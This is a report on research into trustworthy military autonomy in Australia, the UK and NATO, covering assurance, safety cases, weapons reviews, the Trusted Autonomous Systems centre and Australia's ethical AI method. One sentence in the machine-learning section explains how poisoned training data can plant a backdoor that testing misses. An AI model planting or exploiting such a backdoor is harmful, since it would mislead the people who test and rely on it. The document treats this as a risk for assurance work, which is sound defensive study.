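# Research on trustworthy military autonomy in Australia, the United Kingdom and NATO

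## Trust, assurance and the organisations involved

Research on trustworthy military autonomy concerns when armed forces can reasonably rely on systems that act with little human supervision. These systems range from uncrewed boats and aircraft to software that sorts images for an analyst. The research draws on software engineering, psychology, ethics and the law of war. The United Kingdom, other NATO members and Australia have funded a good deal of it since about 2015.

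Autonomous machines are useful because they can respond to situations that their designers did not foresee, but this ability also makes their behaviour hard to predict. Armed forces' long-standing procedures for certifying aircraft, ships and munitions assume that engineers can specify what a machine should do and then check that it does it. That assumption often fails for machines that learn from data, and much of the research is an attempt to replace it.

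### Autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses among actions to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. The boundary with ordinary automation is blurred. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for engineers who assess robots, gives the example of a kettle that switches itself off when the water boils, which makes a decision of sorts but is automatic rather than autonomous. York expects the word "autonomy" to be used where the environment is open (such as a public road), the range of options is very large, and there is real uncertainty about the situation or the best course of action.

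By those criteria, some well-known machines described as autonomous have little autonomy. In February 2021 an Australian uncrewed aircraft, the Loyal Wingman, completed a test flight that Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, describe as a hint of fully autonomous flight, but the aircraft followed a pre-programmed route under remote supervision.

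The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence, defines autonomous systems more narrowly. Its *Building Blocks for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) counts a system as autonomous only if it uses artificial intelligence to determine its own course of action. The difference is small in practice because the AI components cause most of the problems.

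### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. A person's trust can change even if the system's trustworthiness does not, and vice versa.

In a hypothetical example, a small drone films a road while its software labels each passing vehicle as a car, bus, lorry, ambulance or armoured carrier. An analyst watches the video and reports the traffic. In summer trials the software gets 97 labels in 100 right, and after a month of good results the analyst stops checking them. When it snows, the software, which learned from summer footage, begins to label snow-covered buses as military lorries. The analyst passes the errors on, still trusting the software as much as before although it has become less trustworthy.

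A crew can also trust the software too little. Suppose the manufacturer fixes the winter fault, and the new version labels vehicles better than a tired analyst does. On its first day, it labels a hay bale as a tank. The crew switch the labels off and go back to counting by eye, and they miss vehicles that the software would have caught.

According to Dstl's 2021 guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an organisation without sufficient assurance may use a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, after missing valuable opportunities. Encouraging operators to be more trusting would help the crew with the hay bale but make things worse for the analyst in the snow. Both need good information about how accurate the labels are, and in which conditions.

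### Assurance and the safety case

York defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property", which falls short of a guarantee. A machine can be assured only for a stated property, such as accuracy on a certain class of images or staying below a certain height. Engineers also use the word for the work of producing that confidence.

In its guide, Dstl distinguishes evidence about the process (how the developers worked, which standards they followed, their track record) from evidence about the product, which comes mostly from tests and trials. It also tells developers to look for failures, because a team with no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, how many machines are in service and for how long, so a few drones on a week's trial need less than a fleet of airliners.

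A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the drone, the top claim might be that the labels are safe as an aid to an analyst who watches European roads by day. Under it would come narrower claims:

- the test footage resembles the roads in question;
- the software rarely mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle;
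- it shows "unknown" when a picture is unlike anything in its training;
- the analyst has time to check doubtful labels.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If nobody has run a trial with analysts, the last claim has no support, and a reviewer can see the gap. The argument also applies only to the stated setting. If the unit moves to a desert or starts flying at night, the argument no longer covers its use, even though the software is the same.

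Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the real need. A drone could pass verification by labelling 97 per cent of a test set correctly and still fail validation because the commander needed to know whether lorries carried soldiers or flour.

### Why machine learning strains certification

With conventional software, engineers start from a clear requirement, break it into smaller, more precise ones, and trace each to a particular part of the design. Testers check the small parts and combine the results to judge the whole. Dstl's guide describes several points where this process breaks down for learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

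The first problem is that nobody can write a complete specification. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write rules about pixels that describe an ambulance. They supply thousands of labelled pictures, which serve as part of the specification. The software will not learn what the pictures leave out, and it may learn unintended patterns. For example, if every picture of an armoured carrier shows one in a forest, the software may learn to recognise forests.

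Developers must also choose a loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. A formula that treats all errors alike penalises mistaking an ambulance for an armoured carrier no more than mistaking a car for a van. Dstl's own example is software that reads a stop sign as a 50 mile-per-hour speed limit.

Testing is harder as well. Without a rule for the right answer, testers cannot generate millions of cases and have a computer mark them. Dstl suggests sorting the possible inputs into groups. The widest group contains everything the software can accept, much of it nonsense. A smaller group within it contains the inputs to expect in operation, including pictures from a faulty camera and pictures that an attacker has tampered with. A high score on clean pictures is weak evidence that the software will handle either of these. When a test fails, it can be difficult to know how to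 change the algorithm. Any change requires new tests, as does a move to different hardware, because the small computer on a vehicle may store numbers less precisely than the one the developers used for training.

Dstl's *Building Blocks* asks developers whether data from one context or period will represent what the system meets later. War makes this harder to ensure, because armed forces gather much of their data in peacetime, on their own ranges and with their own vehicles, whereas an enemy has different vehicles and good reason to hide or disguise them. An enemy can also attack the software itself. Changes to an image that no person would notice can cause the software to label it wrongly. An attacker who alters a small amount of training data can plant a backdoor, which ordinary testing may well miss because it changes the software's behaviour only in circumstances the attacker chooses.

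Engineers can reduce the assurance a learned component needs by surrounding it with conventional software that they know how to certify, such as a simple monitor that checks its outputs and brings the vehicle to a safe stop when something looks wrong. But Dstl concedes that a machine that spends most of its time stopped is of little use, and stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a level crossing. In 2021 Dstl considered that the field still had no recognised good practice, so developers had to argue each case separately. How much assurance is enough for a given risk also remained an open question.

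### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges each member state to determine whether international law would forbid, in some or all circumstances, the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. Devitt and Copeland, both of the University of Queensland (Devitt also worked at Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre), infer that users must be reasonably confident of how an autonomous weapon will behave before they deploy it, because a thorough review has to establish that operators understand its functions, its limits and the likely consequences of its use. A lawyer conducting such a review therefore needs much the same evidence as an engineer writing a safety case. Australia has relied on these reviews in international debate, arguing that no specific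 ban on autonomous weapons is needed at this time if states uphold existing law. An Australian Senate committee had been less sure in 2015 and recommended support for a separate regulatory regime. Others want a rule requiring meaningful human control, which roughly means that people can make informed, timely choices about what a system does and can answer for the result, though its exact content is disputed.

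### Who pays for the research and who does it

The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) is the Australian government's defence research agency. It reported 2,221 staff at eight sites (DSTG, 2024). Three divisions share its work on autonomy. One handles autonomy together with computing and cyber security, another covers robotic vehicles, and a third studies human decision-making and human control.

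DSTG also funds outside organisations. Its main instrument was a fund of A$730 million over the decade to 2026, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Next generation technologies for Australia's defence and national security*. The fund supported university networks, small firms and Defence Cooperative Research Centres, in projects worth from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of dollars. The department invests in these centres alongside partners. According to the Cooperative Research Centres Association's *Defence Cooperative Research Centres (DCRCs)*, each centre aims to link industry, especially small and medium-sized firms, with academics and defence scientists to work on a single technology. The first centre focused on trusted autonomous systems.

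"Trusted Autonomy" was still one of six research priorities in the Australian Department of Defence's *Accelerating Asymmetric Advantage* (2024), but its short description focuses on security, resilience, and tracking and intercepting targets under supervision, and does not mention how to establish trust. The department's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists "Autonomous systems" and "Artificial intelligence" separately and drops the word "Trusted". This does not necessarily mean less research on trust. The department is also still pursuing outside research centres. In August 2026 it opened a competition to run the first of a new type, the Defence Research Centre, which will focus on energy, according to its *New Defence Research Centre to strengthen Australia's defence innovation ecosystem* (2026).

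Dstl both carries out and buys research. It dates from 2001 and employs around 4,800 people, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026). According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)* (2025), the ministry owns Dstl and is its main customer, and Dstl covers its running costs by charging for its work. A directorate under the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser commissions the main research programme, while other parts of the ministry, other departments and foreign governments can give Dstl tasks directly. Around half of the science and technology budget goes to industry and universities, according to Dstl (2025).

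Dstl's guidance becomes binding only if the ministry puts it into its own rules. *Building Blocks* carries a notice that it does not represent departmental or government policy.

The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) works differently again. It has a marine research centre in Italy that does research for paying customers, but for its joint studies it relies on what member nations choose to contribute. Nations pay the salaries of their own experts and lend their time. The NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) puts the network at about 5,000 people and nearly 400 activities, and describes how a study comes about:

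1. Someone in a nation, in the network or in a NATO body proposes a subject, and at least four nations agree to support it.
2. One of the standing committees, most of which go by the name of panels, endorses the proposal unanimously. Human Factors and Medicine is one such panel, Information Systems Technology another.
3. A board of senior national science officials approves it, under a procedure in which two weeks of silence count as consent.
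4. A research task group does the work, for three years at most, and usually publishes a report.

If the idea is immature, an exploratory team first studies its feasibility, usually for a year. Four years can therefore pass between a proposal and its findings, which is a long time in machine learning.

Nations are attracted to NATO research by the chance to pool resources. Dstl's *UK involvement in NATO science and technology activities* estimates the return at 10 to 100 times the value of Dstl's own contribution. Dstl takes part in this work and recruits others to it, so the estimate is not independent, but pooling clearly makes sense for sea trials and shared data sets that no single nation would pay for.

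The reports are limited evidence of NATO's views. In *Artificial Intelligence Review*, a survey of the STO's own research, Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022) warn that the studies follow no agreed STO-wide terminology, so two reports may use the same word to mean different things. Many of the reports require a login for member and partner nations, and a minority are available only to people who need to know. The survey carries a disclaimer that it does not state the official position of NATO or any government.

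### The cases

Three of the nine cases are Australian: the research centre, a method for handling ethical risk, and work on getting uncrewed vessels and aircraft legally approved. Three are British: the University of York's safety case method, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, and research on human-machine teaming, which means designing for people and machines to work as one unit and divide tasks between them. Two are groups of NATO studies, one on human control and the other on the technical soundness of machine learning. The last case is a set of trials under AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. American programmes, including those of the defence research agency DARPA, serve as a comparison.

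All nine deal with the grounds for relying on a machine, and all have enough of a public record for an outsider to follow. Requiring a public record favours published guidance over classified testing, which may hold some of the best evidence. Each entry covers what the work is supposed to assure, the steps and evidence it relies on, and who adopted it. Adoption is considered separately because it is poor evidence of quality, since a ministry can adopt an untested method or pass over a well-tested one.

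## Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre

The Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (TAS) is a Brisbane-based company through which the Australian and Queensland governments paid firms and universities to develop autonomous systems together. It opened in 2018 as the first Defence Cooperative Research Centre. In a 2024 account in Defence Connect, the centre counted 23 projects and two "common-good activities", which produced guidance on ethics, law and assurance. Companies led the projects and generally own the results. There is very little public evidence of how well their machines work.

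### Program Tyche

DSTG had funded research on trusted autonomy since July 2015 under the name Program Tyche. *Program Tyche* (Scholz, Bolia and colleagues, 2017) describes the first two years of that research. In the foreword, Alex Zelinsky, then the Chief Defence Scientist, explains why the armed forces needed something different from the robots already used in Australian ports and mines. Those robots work in areas closed to people, and when something goes wrong, operators shut them down and send in a repair team. In a war, nobody has that much control over the surroundings, and an enemy is trying to make the machines fail.

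Jason Scholz, who led the Tyche programme, wondered why autonomous systems always seemed to be "just around the corner". He suggested that they might not be resilient or clever enough, that they might have the wrong kind of intelligence, or that people might not trust them, and Tyche had a research theme for each possibility.

Only a few of the centre's projects studied trust directly. In one, researchers from DSTG and Macquarie University asked what would lead people to trust a machine to make or recommend life-and-death decisions. They gave participants versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing some people to save others, with the military details removed. The choices stood in for judgements about proportionality, the rule in the law of war against attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. The participants' reasoning was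 complex and varied, so there was no common human judgement for a machine to copy. The researchers recommended designing an algorithm around legally defensible factors, then testing whether military personnel trusted it.

Other projects were relevant to trustworthiness. Scholz developed a training method for image recognition that reduces the harm done by the software's mistakes, which is one way to address loss functions that treat all errors alike. A project with the University of Melbourne worked on planning methods that account for dead ends, or situations from which a machine cannot recover. Much of the rest was more familiar robotics, including swarms, an underwater glider, navigation without GPS and a tiny aircraft modelled on a dragonfly.

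### Founding and money

Australia's interest in trusted autonomy had as much to do with military competition as with safety. Slides for a 2016 symposium, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG)'s *ISTAS 2016 Welcome Address* (2016), set the research beside the American "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to counter rivals' missiles with strengths that included uncrewed systems and undersea warfare. The same year, a defence white paper named trusted autonomous systems as one of nine critical areas for the Next Generation Technologies Fund, DSTG's main fund for outside research. ADBR reported that the area received A$2 million of the A$5.7 million awarded in an early round of the fund's university grants, more than any other area.

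The defence industry minister, Christopher Pyne, announced the centre in December 2017. The Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017) lists its founding members as BAE Systems Australia, the munitions and drone developer DefendTex, RMIT University and the department itself, represented by DSTG. The federal government promised A$50 million over seven years. Queensland won a competition to host the headquarters and contributed another A$50 million in cash and in-kind support. Pyne formally launched the centre at a robotics conference in Brisbane on 22 May 2018, according to ADBR. Tyche was due to move into the centre, and Scholz became its chief executive.

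The federal government awarded the grant without a competition. GrantConnect, the government's grants register, lists it as A$55 million including tax, with a term from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024 (*Defence Cooperative Research Centre (DCRC)*, 2020).

### The industry-led model

The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) originally proposed the centre to turn university research into equipment the forces could deploy, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Defence CRC for trusted autonomous systems proposed*. The design that followed gives companies the leading role. Under the procedure in DSTG's *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program*, the department chooses a research field, and the minister names a chair, who recruits founding members and writes a plan. If the minister approves the plan, the centre becomes a company with its own board and signs a grant agreement.

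The centre then draws up project proposals with its members and a scientific and engineering advisory panel. The board approves the projects and decides who takes part. A company leads every project, and universities, government laboratories and smaller firms contribute research. Intellectual property generally belongs to the lead company. The department receives a free licence to use it for research, so it presumably has to buy the finished product to put it into service.

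During a project, the centre's staff reviewed technical progress and helped design trials, while DSTG scientists worked alongside the company and university teams. The department evaluated the centre every year against its goals. The rules also required an external evaluation in the second-to-last year of funding, which would have been around 2022 or 2023. No such evaluation appears to be public.

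The centre ran its common-good activities separately because they met a need that no single company had much reason to pay for. Glen Schafer, a later chief executive, told Defence Connect that developers lacked established assurance and accreditation requirements suited to autonomous systems. The centre's response included an online guide for operators (the RAS Gateway), a toolkit for responsible AI and a code of practice for vessels. The centre also helped individual projects with ethics, law and assurance, which its information sheet describes as its distinguishing feature.

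Six of the 23 projects and one of the common-good activities used money from the federal fund. An earlier sheet from Trusted Autonomous Systems lists six projects, probably the same ones, with three under large contractors (Boeing, BAE Systems and Thales) and three under smaller firms. One of the smaller firms' projects produced Athena AI, software that helps to identify objects in video.

### What the projects built

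Most public accounts of the main projects come from the companies and their partners. These accounts describe successful demonstrations but give no error rates, failure counts or comparisons with a human crew.

The Thales project, "Mine Counter Measures in a Day", aimed to clear sea mines from the very shallow water where troops come ashore. Turbulence, cloudy water and changing depth make it hard for underwater vehicles to operate there. The team built a group of vehicles to map the area, pick out objects that look like mines and place a charge beside each one, though the team only simulated placing the charges. Thales describes a three-year project worth more than A$14 million, while Flinders University's *Underwater crawler to detect mines* gives three and a half years and A$15 million. The partners showed the equipment on an Adelaide beach and later in Sydney. No figures are available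 for the share of mines the vehicles found or how often they mistook rocks for mines.

The project also lacked an obvious buyer. In 2024 the department cancelled its purchase of an autonomous mine-clearing system, mainly to save money, according to EX2's *Thales Australia and partners explore autonomous MCM technologies*. The department had already rejected a bid from Thales.

BAE Systems spent four years on TAGVIEW (Trusted Autonomous Ground Vehicles in Electronic Warfare), software meant to let several uncrewed vehicles carry out a mission together while spotting and avoiding threats. The Army already had suitable test vehicles, because BAE had begun converting two M113 armoured personnel carriers to drive themselves in 2019, and ASDNews' *Autonomy Pivotal for a Future Ready Australian Army* (2019) reported that the centre's other partners could use them too. In the TAGVIEW demonstrations,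 several M113s changed position, carried supplies and searched an area, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *BAE and TAS pass milestone for uncrewed vehicles*. An Army officer said a person remained in the loop, directing the system. The announcement does not include how often that person had to step in, which would be a useful measure of the autonomy achieved.

For the patrol boat trial, the shipbuilder Austal approached the government with an unsolicited bid to convert one of the Navy's retiring patrol boats, according to its project manager in *Australia progresses autonomous patrol boat project* (Rahmat, 2024). Austal received the former HMAS *Maitland* in June 2022, renamed it *Sentinel* and began sea trials in October 2023. Software from Greenroom Robotics plans a route and avoids collisions using radar, camera images and the identification signals that ships broadcast. A separate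 Austal program monitors the engines and reports warning signs, such as unusual temperatures, so that the navigation software can adjust the speed.

Austal says the 57-metre *Sentinel* was by far the largest vessel yet operated remotely and autonomously in Australia. Its final trials took place off Western Australia in March and April 2024, with a small crew on board to take over if necessary, according to Naval News' *Austal Completes Sea Trials for Royal Australian Navy's Patrol Boat Autonomy Trial*. One aim was to learn how long the ship's machinery could run unattended, which matters because the ship was designed for engineers to make repairs on board. Austal says the trial met its objectives, but it has not said how long the machinery ran unattended or how many times the crew took over.

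The spectrum project has the best record of adoption. Radios, radars and data links compete for the same frequencies, and autonomous machines that lose their links may be left unsupervised. In 2019 Consunet, an Australian software firm, began work on DUST, a system that uses machine learning to plan and allocate frequencies. Australian Defence Magazine reported that by the time the project ended, parts of DUST were already going into a military programme for managing the electromagnetic spectrum, and Lockheed Martin Australia was working with Consunet to include it in a proposed air battle management system. This suggests that engineers with a product to deliver found the software useful, but there are no published tests of how it copes with jamming.

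Boeing's surveillance project was the quickest. Boeing Australia (2020) reported that within a year it had trained software in simulation and flown it on an uncrewed aircraft, which found and classified targets, planned its own route and coordinated with other aircraft. Scholz stressed the need to do this in "degraded" conditions, for example without a reliable data link. Software trained in simulation is also most likely to go wrong in such conditions, because simulated sensors and weather tend to be cleaner than real ones. Boeing did not describe how degraded the conditions were in the flight tests or how many targets the aircraft missed.

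### Speed and openness

Supporters of the model argue that letting companies lead projects gets research into service faster. McDowell, the founding chair, wanted industry-led projects to move technology quickly from universities into companies and then to the armed forces. Schafer said owning the intellectual property had helped the industry partners succeed. A firm that owns a product has a reason to finish it and find a buyer.

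The evidence that the model was faster is weak. Boeing flew within a year, but TAGVIEW took four years and ended with a demonstration. Government scientists could also reach a demonstration quickly. Tyche lists a joint flight trial with the Americans, on navigation without GPS, in April 2016, nine months after the programme began, though some of the work may have started earlier. If company leadership had an advantage, it was more likely in the later step from demonstration to purchase. DUST supports that view. The mine-clearing project shows that a purchase also depends on budgets and on what the forces want that year, whoever leads the research.

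Company ownership is only part of the reason the centre's research was less open. Tyche reported 58 published papers for its first year, while the centre's 2024 account of its projects gives no comparable figure. But Tyche restricted some of its findings to official use, including a report on flight trials for urban operations. The register entry for the centre's grant marks neither the contract nor its outputs as confidential, which suggests that the restrictions arose in individual projects, because of commercial interest, military secrecy or both.

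Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a navy would not want an enemy to know what proportion of mines its vehicles miss. But an enemy seems unlikely to gain much from knowing how often *Sentinel*'s crew took the controls in peacetime, and that number would help regulators and other shipbuilders. The firm that owns the system has an obvious reason to withhold a bad figure, so a funder could make the release of basic safety results a condition of the grant.

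### "Trusted" as a research question and as a label

Troath, a researcher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, traced in 2022 how trusted autonomous systems became an Australian defence priority. Trust, ethics and control are prominent themes in that history, along with staying ahead of adversaries, working with allies, keeping soldiers out of danger, and building small, cheap, single-use machines. Most of these are reasons for wanting autonomous systems at all, and they would have led to much the same research under another name.

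The centre's leaders often treated trust as a condition for people accepting the technology. Schafer said that without trust, the technology lacks the "social licence" that users need before they will accept it, and Tyche had listed people's distrust among the obstacles to adoption. These statements concern trust rather than trustworthiness, and a successful demonstration can increase trust while providing only weak evidence that the machine deserves it. In the TAGVIEW announcement, the Army officer said the success of the M113 demonstrations showed that "we can create trusted autonomy". The announcement does not indicate whether the soldiers relied on the vehicles, or whether they would have been right to.

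In most of the main projects, "trusted" was largely a label for autonomy that was meant to be reliable. Trust itself was a research question in Tyche's experiments with human subjects and in the common-good work on ethics, law and assurance.

### After the grant

The Next Generation Technologies Fund, which financed the centre, closed before the centre's grant ran out. In April 2023 the government announced the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, with A$3.4 billion over ten years, to replace both the fund and a related programme for industry. A strategic review had found the two programmes "no longer fit for purpose", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Government announces most significant reshaping of Defence innovation in decades* (2023). The accelerator started work on 1 July 2023. Existing contracts continued on their agreed terms, according to the Defence Science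 and Technology Group's *Next Generation Technologies Fund*, so the centre could finish its work.

Trusted autonomy was a priority of the wider programme to which the accelerator belongs, but the accelerator starts from defined military missions and tries to link development directly to purchasing. One mission, announced in May 2025, is to find Australian technology for stopping small drones. A separate part of the accelerator funds longer partnerships between DSTG, universities and industry, according to FLEET's *Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA)*. These partnerships are the nearest equivalent to the centre's work. The 2023 announcement did not provide for common-good guidance.

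It is unclear what became of the centre after June 2024. The programme's rules allowed one extension of up to three years, but there is no public sign that the centre received one. In its 2024 account, the centre already called the common-good products its "legacy", and Schafer hoped that it could "continue to play a role". A conference programme, Defence iQ's *Glen Schafer*, still billed Schafer as chief executive for a panel in November 2025, so the company probably survived in some form. The commercial technology presumably stayed with the firms that own it. No public record shows who is now responsible for the toolkit, the online guide and the code of practice, whose guidance on law and regulation will go out of date if nobody maintains it.

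University research has continued under other arrangements. The University of Adelaide's *CADR-RAS 2024 Showcase* (2024) reports that a separate centre for defence robotics displayed 22 projects from 11 universities in August 2024. The Australian National University's *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains* (2024) summarises a June 2024 workshop, which DSTG joined, on how to put theories of trustworthy autonomy into practice. The practical problem was still open in November 2026, when Ferguson (2026) asked in *Embracing autonomy in the land domain* how to validate the many autonomous systems on the market and make them work together.

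Political attention has meanwhile moved towards quantity. In early 2026 a committee of the Australian Parliament examined uncrewed systems in a chapter titled *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, which does not mention the centre. The government had committed more than A$10 billion to such systems, much of it for sophisticated machines such as the Ghost Shark submarine. Several witnesses wanted more cheap, expendable ones. Mick Ryan, a retired major general, estimated that a war would probably require hundreds of thousands of short-range drones. The committee declined to judge the balance between sophisticated and cheap systems because it had not seen the full list of planned purchases, but it recommended more attention to low-cost systems and to how quickly Australian factories could produce them.

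Assurance matters more at that scale, because a fault too rare to appear in a trial will recur across a large fleet. Ryan argued in evidence to the committee that armies have long experience of establishing trust in subordinates and holding them to account, and now need to adapt it to machines. The analogy has limits, because a commander can question a soldier about a decision and expect the lesson to carry over to similar cases, but cannot safely assume the same of a learned component. The committee acknowledged that it had received limited evidence of how the department ensures compliance with international policy, but was satisfied that the forces were meeting their legal requirements. It recommended that the government make sure the rules on autonomous systems are fit for purpose.

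## Australia's method for ethical AI in defence

The Australian method for ethical AI in defence is a set of questions and planning documents that help developers find ethical risks in a military project and make named people responsible for them. Devitt, Gan and colleagues developed it from a 2019 workshop in Canberra and described it in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2020). Two of the four authors worked for the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, and the others came from DSTG and the Royal Australian Air Force. The Department of Defence released the report in February 2021, with a notice that it gives the views of workshop participants and is not Defence's official position.

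### The Canberra workshop

The workshop ran from 30 July to 1 August 2019 and drew 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants included officers, government scientists, philosophers, lawyers, and representatives of the International Committee of the Red Cross and arms manufacturers such as BAE Systems and Thales. They sat at eight tables, each discussing a different military use of AI, from attacking targets to managing personnel. The organisers saw significant evidence that AI would affect command more than any other function, but they left it out because they thought it overlapped with the other subjects and would confuse the civilians.

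Participants typed their ideas into an online platform as simple propositions that a reasonable person could accept or reject. Others voted on each proposition and attached evidence for or against it, from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed papers. Devitt, who was chief executive of the company that licensed the platform, declared the interest, and Defence used the platform free of charge.

Only 56 of the 104 attendees used the platform. They entered 84 propositions and cast 964 votes. A proposition passed if more than 80 per cent of voters agreed with it, at least 12 people had contributed, and it had at least three pieces of evidence whose combined weight scored high enough. The organisers then consulted further within Defence, compared the results with existing ethics frameworks and arrived at 20 topics, so it is hard to tell how much of the final list came from the vote.

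A side effect of the scoring was that contentious ideas scored near zero, because evidence against a proposition cancelled evidence for it. The organisers set those ideas aside for later study. The remaining topics are therefore mostly ones people already agreed on, such as the need for testing, and the method is less useful for questions that divide people.

### The five facets

The organisers sorted the topics into five groups, which they called facets, and gave each a question.

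| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for the AI? | Command; education |
| Governance | How do people control it? | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| Trust | On what grounds can people trust it? | Authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability (not depending on foreign suppliers); supply chain; testing and evaluation |
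| Law | How can people use it lawfully? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability; explainability |

The main worry about responsibility is that operators will take the blame for failures that began elsewhere. Programmers, buyers, commanders and others all contribute to a decision that involves AI, but the operator is closest to the accident. Participants wanted commanders to learn enough about a system to take responsibility for its use.

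One practical problem for governance is that users have to know what a confidence score means. If software labels an object with a score of 65 per cent, that score may only compare the categories the software has learned. It may not show that the object belongs to none of them, which is what an analyst most needs to know when something unfamiliar appears.

Devitt and colleagues divide trust into competence, which covers skill, reliability and experience, and integrity, which covers motives, honesty and character. A machine has no integrity, so its users depend on the integrity of the people who built and deployed it. For example, people follow a navigation app's directions while distrusting the company that collects their data. Most of the topics under the trust facet, such as safety and testing, are about whether a system is trustworthy. The topic "authority pathway" covers software that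 helps a commander make a lawful decision, for example by drawing attention to evidence that an approaching aircraft is civilian.

The law facet has no equivalent in Australia's civilian AI principles or in the American military ones. Participants suggested that software could recognise a red cross or a gesture of surrender and so prevent mistaken attacks. Devitt and colleagues point out that enemies have used ambulances as bombs, and someone could put a false emblem on a military vehicle so that the software misidentifies it. Traceability concerns records that let an investigator retrace a decision after something has gone wrong.

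### The checklist

A project team can start with the checklist, which has six items:

1. the military setting in which the AI will work;
2. the kinds of decision it supports;
3. how it fits with its human operators, and what protects it against misuse;
4. the ethical frameworks that the team will use;
5. the experts who will guide development;
6. suitable verification and validation.

Under the method, developers are meant to consider ethical risks early in design and again throughout testing, but the checklist has no deadline and no completed example. For the drone that labels vehicles, the second entry might read, "The labels help an analyst count traffic and do not select targets." If the unit later wanted to pass the labels to an artillery crew, the entry would no longer be true, and the team would have to reconsider everything that followed from it. The checklist is much less demanding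 than a safety case because it mostly calls for descriptions rather than evidence that a claim is true.

### The risk matrix

The ethical risk matrix is a register of ethical risks, similar to the registers developers already keep for technical risks. The project team fills in one row for each activity and updates it as the work proceeds. Devitt and colleagues give one completed row, about bias, which appears below next to a hypothetical row for the drone.

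| Column | Published example | Hypothetical row for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "AI project activity" | Train the software to label vehicles in winter |
| Ethical issue | Unjust bias in the algorithm | Law, protected symbols: snow may cover the red cross on an ambulance |
| Risk | High | High: the analyst could report an ambulance as a military lorry |
| Actions | Evaluate bias and reduce it | Film marked ambulances in snow, retrain, and test on footage kept out of training |
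| Timeline | First and second quarters | Finish before the winter trial |
| Outcome | Less risk to the project, such as more support from stakeholders | Error rate for snow-covered ambulances below a limit agreed with the legal adviser |
| Assignee | "Stakeholder #1" | The engineer in charge of training data, by name |
| Status | 50 per cent complete | Footage collected; retraining not started |

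The published row is too vague to be much use. A reader cannot tell who might suffer from the bias, how the team would measure it or what half of the work involves. The instructions for the risk column are also odd for an ethical tool, because the team estimates the risk that ignoring the issue poses to the project's objectives, when the people most at risk may have nothing to do with the project.

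The drone row is easier to check because a reviewer could ask to see the footage and the test results. But the most difficult decision is choosing the "limit agreed with the legal adviser", and the matrix provides only a place to record it.

### The plan for contractors

The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), is for larger projects whose ethical risk exceeds "a certain threshold", which is not defined. The contractor writes the plan, and Defence uses it to follow progress and to prepare for an Article 36 weapons review.

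Devitt and colleagues include a draft specification of the kind that Defence attaches to contracts to set out what a contractor's document must contain. It covers the same topics as the checklist in more detail. The contractor must name its legal and ethical experts, list the design milestones at which it will run legal and ethical tests, explain how it will supervise subcontractors, and work out what training operators and maintainers need. It must also describe how it will answer each of the five facet questions. For example, the contractor might commit to testing the ambulance labels with real analysts before the design is final, and state who will see the results.

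The plan has more force than the other tools because a contract can require it. But it was still a draft awaiting comment from Defence and industry. Australia had no ethical AI framework for defence at the time, but the plan lists an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" among its reference documents, with Xs in place of a document number.

### The imagined command and control system

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) reports the first formal application of the method. It is based on Allied IMPACT, an experimental control system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, Allied IMPACT let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, work that might otherwise take about 68 people. The operator chooses a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes which vehicle to send and how. *Case Study* describes an imagined future version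 for use in war, which would also track the operator's voice and eye movements and filter information or take over tasks when the operator was under strain.

The analysis took one person about eight weeks. Gaetjens interviewed engineers, watched a demonstration and examined the system under each of the 20 topics, then wrote seven scenarios about what might go wrong. Nobody was building the imagined system, so the method produced advice for future designers rather than changes to a real design. One suggestion was that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best if its reasoning differs too much from how people are supposed to make such decisions. Another was to let operators design their own plays during a mission, because a short menu of plays could force them to choose one they think is wrong.

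Several findings concerned the whole system rather than any single algorithm. The components came from countries with different standards, and even these close allies did not fully disclose their components' inner workings to each other. Gaetjens and colleagues concluded that testing every interaction between components would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, and recommended common standards for integrating, updating and repairing them.

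The study left open who should be accountable for a bad result. For example, the software might hide a message from an overloaded operator, who then makes a decision without information that turns out to have been vital. Gaetjens and colleagues asked whether it would be fair to hold the operator accountable, and recommended that Defence write a policy on accountability for decisions made by or with AI. They made similar recommendations on training and on the collection and use of data. They also left open whether operators should be able to override software that checks plans against military policy.

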